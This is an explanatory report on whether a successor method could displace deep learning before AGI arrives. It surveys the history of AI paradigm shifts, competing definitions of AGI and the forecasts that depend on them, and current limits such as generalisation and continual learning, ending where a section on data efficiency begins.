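# What could displace deep learning, and what that means for forecasts of artificial general intelligence

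## What is deep learning, and what would count as displacing it?

Deep learning is a way of building AI systems in which a training program gradually adjusts the numbers inside a large neural network until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. It has been the leading approach in AI research since about 2012, and most of the best-known AI systems of the 2020s use it, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other approaches led before it, and another may replace it, either before or after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Which happens first matters for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Much of the argument on the subject makes little progress because people mean different things by "deep learning", "replaced" and "AGI".

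### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. The network's output for a given input depends on its weights. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

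Training starts from random weights and needs a measure of error, the loss: one number that grows as the output moves away from the target. For each weight there is a definite answer to the question of how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. That answer is the gradient for the weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

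A network with a single weight *w*, whose output is *w* times its input, can illustrate the procedure. In this example, an input of 2 should give 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error is 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero.

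In a network with many layers, it is hard to find the gradient for weights far from the output. Backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output backwards, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. It requires that a small change in a weight produce a small, calculable change in the output. Neural networks are designed to meet this condition, but logical rules and ordinary computer programs mostly do not, since changing one symbol in a program tends to break it. This is a large part of why the neural and symbolic traditions are hard to merge.

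### The recipe behind today's systems

Nearly all leading language models use a network design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) contrasts it with the recurrent networks that came before. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time, which makes training slow, and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. By the end of a novel, it has overwritten much of the opening. A transformer processes the whole passage at once. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and then updates each token's numbers based on the other tokens in a series of attention layers. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, but if "baseball" came earlier, attention can remove the animal meaning.

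Training then starts with pretraining, in which the model reads a vast body of human-written text and predicts each next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. No one has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. In post-training, developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries different responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or, for reasoning models, from solving problems correctly. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

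Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to match and even overtake general pretraining in the computing power they use. They also explain that once a model is trained, developers can use extra computation when it answers a question, by letting it reason at length or by sampling many attempts and searching among them. They can also give it retrieved documents and tools such as a code interpreter. The model's weights don't change during any of this. Whatever it picks up during a conversation is only in the text it is processing, and is lost afterwards unless surrounding software saves it and feeds it back in.

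Every training stage uses gradient descent to adjust the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the source of the error signal but not the method of adjustment, which will matter for classifying reasoning models.

Genewein and colleagues write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. They say researchers are trying to add much longer context, working memory, and continual learning, which means lasting learning from new experience after deployment. They cite no survey to support the claim of consensus, and at least one prominent person in the industry does not share that view.

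### Why the definition of AGI moves every forecast

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

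Others put the date much earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told the journalist Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first language models, though they were clumsy, because predicting text enabled them to take on an unlimited range of tasks. If he is right, deep learning has already reached AGI without being displaced. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's and would learn better from much less text. By that standard, whether deep learning can reach AGI without being displaced is still wide open.

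The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). That paper's framework compares a system with a sample of adults across ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It deliberately covers what a system accomplishes and leaves out how. This is the right kind of definition for this report, because one that named a method would settle in advance which method leads to AGI.

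Some definitions of AGI still depend on method. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which counts for a tenth of the total. By this measure, a system with frozen weights cannot reach AGI until developers add to the learning procedure or the software around the model. OpenAI's older standard, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, does not require storing new memories, so a model that never learned anything after its release might conceivably pass.

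Forecast dates can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, attributes the 69-year gap to economic deployment, which it takes the occupations question to include. The definitions that AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, gave to respondents do not support this reading, because the occupations question is also about when machines "could be built" that do the work better and more cheaply. A machine that beats workers at every task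 ought to be able to fill every occupation, so the two dates should nearly coincide. Most of the gap probably reflects how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation".

Sarma and colleagues are more convincing in their general point that forecasts are about different events: when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, or when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

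Some definitions also include cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80% odds that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, 2050 as the likely year. The cost cap makes that date depend on the method used, because a technique that needs much less computation could meet the definition when a less efficient one with the same abilities would not.

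### Four levels at which a successor could enter

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, proposes treating AI methods as a family tree. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor in the transformer, an older one in modern deep learning, and a very old one in the neural networks of the 1950s. We can then ask anyone who says that AGI needs a new paradigm how far back the common ancestor of AGI and present LLMs would be. Four levels of ancestry are worth separating.

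| What loses its place | What would change | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs | Predicting human text stops being the core of training | Transformers, gradient descent |
| Transformers | Another mechanism takes over from attention | Text prediction, gradient descent |
| Gradient-trained deep networks | Another procedure sets the weights | Networks of simple units |
| Neural networks as such | Systems compute with something other than weighted units, such as explicit programs | Digital computers, data |

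Language models and transformers overlap, but neither category contains the other. A language model can run on a network that is not a transformer, and transformers also process images and sound. The broader categories are strictly nested, since every gradient-trained deep network is a neural network.

An Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that AGI will be a neural network, because the human brain is one and is generally intelligent. It adds that AGI will probably also be a deep-learning system, because deep learning looks like a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on computers. The brain shows that neural networks can be enough for general intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence for gradient descent, because the brain could be a neural network without learning by anything similar. The essay acknowledges that the analogy is inexact. The case that neural networks will survive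 is therefore stronger than the case that deep learning will, and the two should have separate probabilities.

### Evolution and paradigm shift

Genewein and colleagues instead distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. A change is an evolution if a very large research community is already pursuing it with models at the frontier of scale. Examples include continual learning, near-unlimited context and training agents to make good decisions in interactive environments. They believe some of these evolutions will be necessary for human-level AGI. A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure, and they think shifts are likely once work on the current paradigm hits a ceiling. Their guesses include networks of spiking neurons on brain-inspired chips, analogue computing, RL instead of text prediction as the first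 stage of training, and explicit world models, which are learned models of how an environment changes.

The distinction is useful for forecasting because one can track the progress of a large research programme, but not an idea that nobody has had yet. It is less reliable for classifying methods, because it depends on the size of the research community as well as the size of the change. Their account lists the state-space model Mamba as an evolution, although its success would mean removing attention, the component that defines a transformer. World models appear in both categories. Any shift that shows promise will also attract many researchers, and it then begins to look like an evolution. Specifying which level a method changes avoids most of these problems.

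### Replacement, absorption, hybrid, or none in time

In this report, a paradigm is the set of methods that most leading systems share. Whether deep learning has been displaced therefore depends on what leading developers use. A laboratory demonstration of a better method would not count as displacement, however convincing.

A challenge to deep learning could end in one of four ways. In a replacement, leading systems use the new method instead of gradient-trained networks. In an absorption, the new idea succeeds as a component or training signal within a deep network, which expands deep learning. In a lasting hybrid, deep learning does some of the work and a different kind of method does the rest, and neither can take over the other's share. Or current methods, with incremental changes, could reach AGI before anything displaces deep learning.

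Hybrids are the hardest of these to recognise. It seems sensible to reserve the term for systems whose general competence would collapse without their non-neural part. A chatbot that calls a calculator is a hybrid in the strict sense, because it combines a network with an ordinary program, but without the calculator it would get worse at arithmetic and its other abilities would stay much the same.

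Five cases show how the classification works.

Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) don't displace anything at any of the four levels. They are transformers, their training begins with text prediction, and RL uses gradient descent to adjust their weights toward higher reward. Deep learning has absorbed RL. If RL also replaced text prediction in the first stage of training, "language model" would become a less accurate term, but the models would still be deep learning.

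State-space models use a compact running summary of the text instead of attention. Even if they replaced transformers entirely, the resulting systems would still be LLMs built with deep learning.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, advocates world models, which learn to predict how situations develop, whereas LLMs learn to predict words. World models would displace LLMs but still learn by gradient descent, and they might keep the transformer.

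Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logical search. They are the natural candidates for a lasting hybrid, but if the network learns to do the symbolic part internally, deep learning has absorbed that part.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for a future system built on the learning algorithms of the human brain. It is the only case here that could replace gradient-trained deep networks. Whether it would do so depends on how much the brain's learning rules turn out to differ from gradient descent, and it might well count as a neural network either way.

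"LLMs will be replaced" and "deep learning will be replaced" are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the two best-known sceptics, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from within deep learning but will not be LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Both reject the LLM route, but a forecaster who classes both views as "needs a new paradigm" misses most of their disagreement.

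This disagreement matters for forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year, which they get by multiplying the gains from better chips (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) and rounding down. If another kind of deep network replaced LLMs, the chips, the data centres and some of the algorithmic gains would carry over. But existing hardware and software might not suit a successor that doesn't use gradient descent, a friction that Genewein and colleagues list. In that case, the tenfold trend would be a poor guide to the successor's progress.

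The order of events matters as much as the level. A new method may come first and produce AGI, in which case the date of AGI depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule. Or current methods may produce AGI first, and the AGI may then invent the method that displaces them. Deep learning would still be displaced, but the date of AGI would follow from trends that people can already measure. A third possibility is that AI systems well short of AGI help researchers find the method that reaches it. Astral Codex Ten expects such help to speed up the search. The date of AGI would then depend on how good current methods become at research and how hard the missing idea is to find.

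## How did deep learning displace the approaches before it?

Neural networks fell out of favor in AI research twice before deep learning took over in 2012 with a kind of network that was already more than twenty years old. The changes of method since the 1950s are the only direct evidence of how one leading approach to AI replaces another.

### From the perceptron to hand-written rules

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a neural network that learned from examples by adjusting a single layer of weights. The New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

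In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out what a single layer cannot do. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron outputs 1 when the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t. Either input alone should produce a 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Two zeros should produce a 0, so t can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so whatever the weights, the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

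A second layer solves the problem, but no way to train one was widely known at the time. Backpropagation existed in some form by 1963, according to Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), and others reinvented it in 1976 and again in the 1980s.

Most researchers turned instead to symbolic AI. They wrote down knowledge as explicit facts and rules, from which their programs drew conclusions by logic. Transformer dates the perceptron's defeat to 1971 or earlier, while Hooker says symbolic methods led from the 1960s. If she is right, Minsky and Papert's book sped up a change that was already under way.

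### The collapse of expert systems

The commercial product of symbolic AI was the expert system. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they identified bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked anything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. In the early 1980s companies bought many such systems, along with expensive computers designed for LISP, the programming language many of them were written in. The market for those computers collapsed around 1987, when ordinary workstations became fast enough to do the same work. Many companies also found that large sets of rules cost too much to keep up to date.

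Expert systems disappointed their buyers, and statistical methods filled the gap over many years, without a decisive contest. The two approaches had already competed in speech recognition. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls a contest sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from data how likely one sound is to follow another. By Sutton's account, the statistical methods won and came to dominate language processing in general over the following decades. They kept that position until about 2015, by which time, Keller and Eisenmann note, deep learning had overtaken them in tasks such as translation.

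### Support vector machines

Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, after several groups showed that backpropagation could train more than one layer, and expectations rose sharply. But networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful, proved very difficult to train, and many researchers concluded that training one from random weights was hopeless. In the 1990s much of the field moved to other statistical methods, especially the support vector machine (SVM).

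A support vector machine (SVM) treats each example as a point in space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. A mathematical shortcut called the kernel trick allows curved boundaries by comparing the examples in pairs. An SVM's training problem has a single best solution, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. SVMs also did well with the few thousand examples that most researchers had, and they ran on ordinary processors.

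This was a reasonable choice for the data and machines of 1995, but its weakness showed up later. A hundred times as many examples means ten thousand times as many pairs to compare. Simpler SVMs avoid these comparisons, but they need somebody to decide in advance which features of the data matter.

### AlexNet

The ImageNet challenge gave computer vision a common test in 2010. Everyone trained on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every entry on the same hidden test images. An entry could make five guesses per image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winners in 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed image features into SVMs, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%.

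In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a deep convolutional network, now called AlexNet, which slides small filters of learned weights across an image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team used extra training data to reach 15.3%. With only the supplied photographs its error was 16.4%, which is the fairer comparison and still leaves a gap of almost ten percentage points.

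Deep networks won every later contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

Little in AlexNet was new. Hooker dates deep convolutional networks to 1982 and their first combination with backpropagation to 1989. But by 2012 there was far more labelled data, and computation was far cheaper. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips sold for video games that are also good at multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers.

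Technique also mattered. The network's units passed positive sums through unchanged, which made training several times faster than with the smooth functions then common. The team also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network can't rely on particular combinations of them. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says the team could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units, and that without dropout the network overfitted badly, memorising its training images at the expense of performance on new ones.

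In a prologue to the paper's 2017 reprint, the three recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators at about the time of the contest, on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A ten-point lead on a test that the SVM researchers had entered themselves was much harder to dismiss.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

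The most recent shift happened within deep learning. Until 2017, most language researchers used recurrent networks, especially the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design with better control over what it keeps in memory. Transformers replaced recurrent networks within about three years.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained both on the same web text, in passages of the same length, and compared their loss at different sizes. For transformers the results followed a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, data or training computation:

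loss ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position, and N₀ is a constant. Doubling the weights lowers the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16%. LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect if the LSTM's fixed-size memory was losing the earlier text.

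In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and found that transformers saved more computation at larger scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The trend extrapolates to about 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017.

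The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−a for LSTMs and C^−b for transformers, where C is computation and b is larger than a. The transformer's saving then grows as C^(1 − a/b). The paper's yearly growth rates imply that the saving slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computation.

All of this evidence comes from very small models, and few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted curves to 230 published models, credited the transformer with only about a sevenfold gain, although Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for a 60-fold gain. We can be more confident that the transformer was an improvement than about how large the improvement was.

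### How long each change took

| Succession | Idea | Dominance | Lag | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI over the perceptron | Mid-1950s | By 1971 | Up to 15 years | Proofs of the perceptron's limits; languages suited to logic |
| Statistical methods over hand-written rules | 1970s | 1990s | About 20 years | Expert systems disappointed buyers; more recorded speech and text |
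| SVMs over neural networks | 1992 (kernel form) | About 2000 | About 8 years | Better theory; small data sets on ordinary processors |
| Deep convolutional networks over SVMs | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years | GPUs; ImageNet's photographs and shared test; better training techniques |
| Transformers over recurrent networks | 2017 | About 2020 | About 3 years | More GPUs; text from the web |

These dates depend a good deal on judgement. The lag for deep convolutional networks is 23 years counting from 1989, 30 from 1982, and 49 from the first version of backpropagation. Dominance is even harder to date, because statistical methods spread gradually and no single contest marked the change.

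These five cases show that a leading method can lose its place within a few years of a convincing demonstration, and that an approach most experts have written off can come back. Convolutional networks took 23 years to produce the 2012 result, and most vision researchers then switched to them within two or three years.

Five cases are too few for a reliable average, especially when the lags range from 3 to 23 years, which is a reason for caution when forecasters compute probabilities from past intervals. The cases are also not independent. Three involve neural networks losing or regaining ground, and all five occurred while computing was getting steadily cheaper. The smallest change, from one kind of deep network to another, had the shortest lag, which may be meaningful but is only one observation.

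The table also has survivorship bias, because it includes only successes. Nobody keeps a full list of the methods that looked as if they might replace the leading one but didn't. For example, few people outside the field have heard of capsule networks, a redesign of image-recognition networks that Hinton and two colleagues published in 2017, the same year as the transformer. Without a count of such failures, we can't estimate how likely any particular challenger is to succeed.

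### The bitter lesson

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the history has a pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps in the short term and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and eventually a breakthrough comes from methods that use search and learning to exploit much more computation. He calls this the bitter lesson because the researchers had wanted the approach based on human insight to succeed. In chess, most specialists had tried to program in an understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed the same course about twenty years later.

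AlexNet fits the pattern well, since a network that learned its own features beat systems that used features designed by experts. The rise of statistical methods over hand-written rules fits too. But AlexNet's designers still built in some knowledge by using a convolutional network, which is designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture.

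The perceptron, by contrast, was a learning method that lost to hand-written knowledge, which was probably the better choice on the computers of 1970. Sutton can accommodate this because he grants that built-in knowledge helps at first, but then his lesson holds only over decades. SVMs and recurrent networks also fit the lesson awkwardly, because they are general learning methods themselves. They lost to methods that could turn additional computation into better performance, and researchers found those methods mostly by trying them.

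The bitter lesson suggests that methods that depend on experts writing down what they know are unlikely to displace deep learning, but it leaves open the possibility that a learning or search method could do so by making better use of computation than deep learning does.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

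Neural networks are her main example. Training one consists largely of matrix multiplication, which can be split into many small calculations that run at the same time. The ordinary processors of the 1980s executed one instruction at a time and fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel. Several groups built special machines, but most were designed for logic programming, and the few neural-network chips had no mass market to pay for them. Software was also an obstacle, because LISP and Prolog, the standard languages of AI until the mid-1990s, were good for logic but clumsy for neural networks. GPUs removed the hardware obstacle by accident. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

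This explains much of the delay but doesn't fully explain the timing. Hooker cites work from as early as 2004 on running neural networks on GPUs, eight years before AlexNet. ImageNet did not exist in 2004, and the Toronto team says the networks of the 1980s had lacked labelled data as well as computation.

A good fit with hardware seems to help a method win, but doesn't seem to be enough to keep it ahead. Expert systems had the dominant programming languages and computers designed around them, and they still collapsed.

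Transformers won partly because they process a whole passage at once, which suits GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues' 77-fold estimate excludes this advantage because they counted arithmetic operations rather than hours. If the estimate is even roughly right, transformers were also better for reasons other than their fit with the hardware.

### Lock-in and the next lag

The same forces now favour deep learning. Chipmakers design their products around matrix multiplication because their customers need it. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A chip pays off only if people keep needing it for more than three years, so designers avoid designing for methods that nobody uses yet. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their unusual operations made them very slow on GPUs and on Google's specialised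 AI chips.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's point that the tools that might enable a scientific revolution are products of the existing paradigm. Lock-in could also occur within deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned to transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it repeatedly.

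Good rivals are even harder to recognise because a method's advantage can depend on scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison, the transformer's advantage was about a tenth of what they estimate for 2017 budgets. They point out that a method could even do worse than the standard one in small tests and overtake it in large ones. Finding out would require paying for a large test. Supporters of a bad idea can make the same argument, and refuting them would also be expensive.

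Transformer reports that three companies pursuing alternatives to LLMs have each raised about $1 billion or more. World Labs and LeCun's AMI Labs work on world models, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence works on reinforcement learning. All three companies still use neural networks, so their systems can run on much the same chips as LLMs.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the next paradigm should produce major results soon after its discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that work is now done. If somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

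This is a good argument about the period after a discovery, provided that the new method runs on existing chips. It is little help in predicting how long the discovery itself will take. Computation was also never the only thing missing, since AlexNet needed labelled photographs too. World models need video of ordinary activities, which is much scarcer than text, and Transformer describes startups paying people to strap cameras to their heads while they cook and do laundry. A new method would also need tuning, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took many years to work out how best to scale transformers.

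Leading companies also need a reason to switch. Astral Codex Ten expects them to avoid the risk of switching while larger LLMs keep getting better, and to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have if progress stalls. Some are already preparing. OpenAI, for example, has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

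## Do current methods have limits that would give a successor its opening?

The perceptron fell out of favor partly because no choice of weights could make it compute exclusive-or, and support vector machines did because they could not make good use of a million photographs. Critics of deep learning think it has weaknesses just as serious, and they most often name five: current systems fail on unfamiliar problems, learn nothing lasting after training, need far more data than people do, have incoherent internal models of the world, and cannot form new concepts. A weakness gives a rival an opening only if the rival doesn't share it and ordinary improvements don't remove it first. Shortages of text, power and money are different because they would slow any method that needed as much of them.

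### Failure on unfamiliar problems

The range of situations covered by a network's training examples is called its training distribution. Gary Marcus has argued for almost thirty years that neural networks do well inside this range and badly outside it. If he is right, more data will widen the range, but networks will still do badly beyond it, while people cope with situations outside their own experience every day. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat strong human players, but at first it could play only on the maps it had trained on, whereas even human beginners have no trouble with a new map.

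Marcus wrote in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, in late 2025, that a paper from Apple had confirmed the weakness even in reasoning models. In that paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit.

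Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test itself had caused much of the collapse. The models had to list every move, and a Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, that is more than the models could output. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, the models wrote correct ones. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, and Apple counted a model as failing when it didn't solve them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), repeated the experiments and found that models easily solved very large river crossings if they were solvable. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation.

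The Hanoi failure is less clearly due to unfamiliarity, since the puzzle and its solution are in countless textbooks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks without an error about 77% of the time. At 99% per move, it will do so only 8% of the time. A small error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. But it doesn't explain Apple's more troubling finding that the chains of reasoning got shorter.

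Marcus also cites a paper in which Arizona State University researchers trained small language models from scratch on artificial letter puzzles, so that they knew exactly what the training data covered. The models' written reasoning broke down on puzzles that differed from that data. The experiment is clean, but models trained only on letter puzzles are a poor guide to models trained on much of the internet.

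ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, is a more direct test of the claim. The player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on games the foundation does not publish. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

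By September the games were less unfamiliar than in March, because developers had had six months to study the public examples and could have trained on similar ones. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that benchmarks lose value partly because training data is contaminated and developers are under pressure to optimise for the test. Still, language models passed the 0.50% score within half a year, so it was not a permanent limit. The strong form of Marcus's claim, that these systems can't handle situations they haven't met in training, no longer fits the evidence.

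A weaker form of the argument for limits survives, which is that success in new games is still far from success at the edge of human knowledge. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that AI solved only 2 of 68 open mathematical problems in a run with a fixed budget. The result shows that gap, though it doesn't show AI falling short of people, since most mathematicians would solve none of the problems. Naam makes a related point about ordinary work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on messy research tasks than benchmarks suggest.

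### No lasting learning after training

An experienced employee is worth more than a new one largely because of what they have learned on the job. A language model's weights stay fixed after release, so it has the same abilities on its thousandth day of work as on its first.

Developers can't simply keep training a network on new data, because it may lose skills it already has. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network stores many skills in the same weights, and the gradient for a new example is calculated to reduce only the error on that example. The usual remedy is to mix old training data with the new, but this is slow and expensive, and nobody does it separately for each user.

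The main reply is that a system can learn without changing its weights if the software around it keeps notes and feeds them back in. ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the best evidence because ARC Prize tested Astra on it with two harnesses (programs that connect a model to the test). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form only OpenAI can read, and condenses older material when the conversation grows long.

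| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely quoted 99.9% is therefore a score for Astra together with OpenAI's memory features. The result is real, and customers can use those features too, but 62.7% is the figure to compare with other developers' models and with the 0.50% in March.

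With its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra scored almost the same at every level of effort shown here. Without it, more effort raised the score by 24 points, and the runs cost more at each level than with it preserved. Astra was probably using much of that computation to repeat earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar result with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with the two memory settings switched on. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the score understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize's own later test bears out the finding.

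Software can supply a good deal of memory, at least for the length of a game, but it is still unknown whether it can do so for years of work. Notes suit facts and plans better than skills that are hard to put into words, and the model has to find and reread the right notes each time. Genewein and colleagues note that some people use "continual learning" broadly, to include saved documents, tools and notes. By that definition, the problem is well on the way to being solved, but if lasting learning has to change the weights, no widely used system has it.

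### The need for far more data than people

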